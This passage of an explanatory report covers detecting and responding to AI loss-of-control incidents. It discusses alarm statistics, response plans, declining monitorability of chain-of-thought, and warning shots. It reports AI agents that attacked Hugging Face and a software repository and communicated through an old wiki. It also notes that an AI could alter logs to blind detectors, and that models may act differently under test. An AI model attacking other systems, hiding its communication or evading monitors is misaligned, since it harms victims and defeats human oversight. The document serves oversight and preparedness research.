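The rating also came three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it could not have warned anyone about it. The scale works better as a summary of how worried people should be in general, like a terrorism threat level, than for diagnosing a particular outage. Such a summary can change quickly. In August, IST asked who else the agents had affected. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that further cases had surfaced by mid-September. In one, OpenAI's agents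 used an old wiki to communicate, and in another they attacked a software repository.

### A rare cause and an imperfect alarm

Diagnosing a particular outage is harder, because an out-of-control AI system is a very unusual cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a system causes 1 in 10,000 unexplained major outages, and that an indicator goes off in 90% of those outages and 1% of the others. False alarms would then far outnumber true ones, and a single alarm would raise the probability that an out-of-control AI system caused the outage from 0.01% to only about 0.9%.

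The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the probability before any alarm, *h* the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *k* the number of independent alarms. The probability that an AI system is behind the outage is then

*p* × *h*^*k* / (*p* × *h*^*k* + (1 − *p*) × *f*^*k*)

With one alarm, this is 0.0001 × 0.9 / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or about 0.9%. A second independent alarm raises it to about 45%, and a third to almost 99%, because each alarm multiplies the odds by *h*/*f*, which is 90 here.

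The answer depends heavily on the starting probability, which nobody knows:

| Share of outages caused by an AI out of control | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 7% |

The starting probability will also change over time. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, which would raise it. A rush of faulty security updates would lower it by adding ordinary outages. An engineer who learned in 2024 that the cause is never a rogue AI may be using a badly outdated figure.

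A probability of 0.9% can still justify a response whose downsides are less than about 1/112 as bad as the harm it would prevent. Saving the logs and calling the AI companies whose agents were active would easily meet that condition. Cutting power to a city would meet it only if the harm prevented were more than a hundred times worse than the blackout.

### Alarms from the same cascade

The jump from 0.9% to 45% requires the second alarm to be independent of the first, and within one cascade it rarely is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest detecting unauthorised resource acquisition through unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permissions, among other signs. When a hospital's main server crashes, its programs connect to backup machines they have never used before, and its engineers request emergency access. The same crash would therefore set off both alarms.

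Suppose that an ordinary outage still sets off the first alarm 1% of the time, but that the second alarm then goes off in half of those cases. In a real case, the second still goes off 90% of the time. The second alarm now multiplies the odds of a real case by 1.8 instead of 90, which raises the probability from 0.9% to 1.6%. Because the alarms tend to go off together even in ordinary outages, each extra one adds little evidence, and reaching even odds would take about eight of them.

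Alarms can also fail together, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. If two detectors read the same log and an AI system can alter it, both may miss the same cases.

Incident counts call for similar caution. IST observed that in all the summer incidents, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Because of these shared conditions, the reports from three organisations are weaker evidence about AI models in general than three unrelated reports would be, though they are good evidence that testing models this way is dangerous.

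Investigators can make their evidence more independent by looking for different kinds of signs in different places and by comparing separate investigations, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did with the stolen credentials.

### Plans for detection and response

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. It also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders, and models may behave differently in a test than in use.

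Their recommendations therefore start with detection. Governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, improve the tests, and share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power. Developers should write and practise escalation procedures. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, which the European Union and California have since introduced for some incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Speed matters because containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

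*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control, and leaves out detection and verification. It deals only with catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Where it is impossible, no response would help, so society has to prepare beforehand, for example by making sure that people can always physically switch off power plants.

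Gruetzemacher divides the "extremely costly" cases by cause. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In an accidental case, people lose control through the way systems interact, such as when many AI agents react to one another faster than anyone can follow. The proposed measures come in three classes of severity:

| Class | Adversarial loss of control | Accidental loss of control |
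|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

Circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly like a trading halt, suit accidental cases. In adversarial cases, officials should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher argues that companies and regulators could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas preparing to shut down national infrastructure requires decisions at the highest level.

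Circuit breakers partly solve the problem of obscure first signs, because they can disconnect agents whose activity exceeds a limit before anyone knows why it did. But automatic protection can also spread a cascade, as the relays did in the 2003 blackout and the trading firms' separate pauses did in the flash crash. Designers of breakers for AI agents have to consider what happens when many breakers trip at once.

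To choose between the two approaches, officials still have to judge whether the cause is an accident or an adversarial system. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that accidental behavior in deeply embedded systems can resemble adversarial action. If officials mistake an adversarial system for an accident, they will fix the apparent fault and switch everything back on, which restores the original danger. OpenAI did something like this on a small scale in July 2026, when it repaired its package server and resumed its tests. The opposite mistake could keep a network offline for weeks after the fault is gone.

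Gruetzemacher also proposes that officials take a class of measure once the incident has done about as much damage as the measure would. This is a sensible starting point if they know the cause. But if the probability that the case is real is 0.9%, the harm in a real case would have to be about 112 times the damage the measure would do. Gruetzemacher partly allows for uncertainty by requiring very high confidence before any class 2 shutdown and by advising against automatic triggers for most of them, since a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. The threshold is also based on damage already done, whereas a shutdown can prevent only the damage still to come.

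### The state of monitoring

All these plans assume that someone can see what an AI system is doing. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One common monitoring method is to have a second AI model review an agent's actions, written reasoning or both.

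In May 2026, AISI predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode unless someone intervened. It then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before their release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

OpenAI's researchers came to a similar conclusion three weeks earlier. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing anything down, and how far they can control what their written reasoning shows. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they led the researchers to expect that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI has no obvious reason to exaggerate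 this, because its own arguments that its models are safe rely partly on reading that reasoning.

In the formula, weaker monitoring means a lower hit rate. If *h* fell from 90% to 45% with everything else unchanged, two independent alarms would raise the probability to about 17% instead of 45%, and a single detector would miss more than half of the real cases. If later models are harder to monitor, a hit rate measured on current models would also overstate the detector's performance on them. Outsiders would struggle to correct for this because, as UK AISI acknowledges, the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

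AI companies tightened their test environments after the summer, but Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do, and that people can't contain behaviour they can't detect. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI defines oversight to include working out afterwards what happened in an incident. If AI systems' written reasoning becomes less informative, that will weaken later investigations as well as live alarms.

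### Whether people would act on a warning shot

Most people who write emergency plans expect the first signals to be partial. The experts IST consulted thought loss of control might emerge gradually, as AI systems accumulate influence in small steps. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies attribution, along with speed, as a substantial problem in AI crises. Chatham House, the British policy institute, thinks complete improvisation would probably be too slow and wants governments to prepare draft agreements for particular kinds of emergency.

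Preparation is limited because planners have to guess what the emergency will look like. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into systems and breaking out of containment, which have both happened, from full escape and infiltration by an AI insider, which have not. Plans based on the first two might fit the others badly. But many useful preparations, such as telephone lists, backup communications and the authority to pause a test, don't depend on the details of the emergency.

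Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the development of superintelligent AI, doubt that warning shots will help much. In *Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall people saying in about 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Both have since happened in tests, and the response was a "collective shrug". Each new attempt is only slightly worse than the one before, so it never becomes news.

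They also expect clear disasters to come from fairly weak AI systems. A superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so a disaster that people survive would point to some other danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might respond that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. A large shock would not guarantee a sensible response either. After COVID-19, governments didn't ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous, although many scientists thought that a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic.

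In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying passengers to the *Titanic* wreck. Its operator, OceanGate, had fitted the hull with sensors and cited them in response to people who thought it would fail. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The *Titan* made several more dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers are in the same position, because they have no theory for working out which measurements indicate danger.

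OceanGate did not strictly need such a theory. It would have been enough to have a rule that any permanent change in the hull would stop diving until someone had explained the change. Space shuttle controllers had a similar rule for hydraulic leaks, and OpenAI now has one for severe alerts. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. A hull has a limited number of ways to fail, while AI researchers may not know which change in a model's behaviour corresponds to the bang.

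The events of 2026 also count against the idea that people barely respond to warnings. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident, restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring, then resumed most testing about eight weeks later. AISI noticed the warning, understood it and acted on it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that safer test environments do nothing to stop companies from building more powerful models. That is a fair objection to the size of the response, but it doesn't support their earlier claim that there was hardly any.

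Some disasters might never become warning shots because nobody would connect them with AI. If a terrorist designed a virus with an AI model's advice, the virus would probably carry no trace of that advice. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. To learn whether an AI model had helped, investigators would first have to find the person responsible and then find out what software they had used. If the person had used a commercial service, the company might still have their conversations, but if they had run a downloaded model on their own computer and then destroyed it, there might be no record.

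Governments don't need to settle the cause before they take precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that risky research had killed millions through COVID-19 would have justified restricting that research. The same reasoning would apply to AI models that can help design viruses, whether or not one had contributed to a particular outbreak. But the history they describe suggests that an unresolved cause makes such restrictions harder to pass, because each side can cite the explanation it prefers.

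Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. The agents had written in plain language that they were attacking another company, and investigators could read this afterwards. A more capable group of agents might leave much less to read, which is one reason to take seriously the possibility that this was the last warning.

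People disagree about what the attack was a warning of. Many AI safety researchers took it as evidence that training had produced models with dangerous aims, while security engineers such as Horatau blamed a badly designed sandbox. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground. A warning shot with two plausible readings can still lead to action, since developers can improve both sandboxes and training, but it is unlikely to change anyone's general view of AI.

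### Old records and new signatures

The best reply to Cotra's worry is that a sign can still be useful long after everyone has missed it. Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old test runs, and investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face partly through the agents' stored messages. An obscure first sign is of little use to the first victim, but it can help protect later ones if someone has kept the records and reviews them.

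Evidence found after an incident can also be stronger than a warning before it, because investigators can search for something specific, such as a stolen credential or an account that the agents used. Before an incident, people can only watch for general signs such as odd network traffic, which ordinary outages often produce. Suppose a specific trace appears in 90% of related incidents and in only 1 in 100,000 unrelated ones. Finding it once would raise the probability that an incident is related from 1 in 10,000 to about 90%, twice the probability after two independent general alarms.

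Searching for specific traces finds incidents that resemble the known one, but might miss a different model that works in another way. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that looking back is possible only if people survive the first incident. The more immediate obstacle is how long organizations keep their logs. A hospital or cloud company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had nothing left from the first signs on 12 May by 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.
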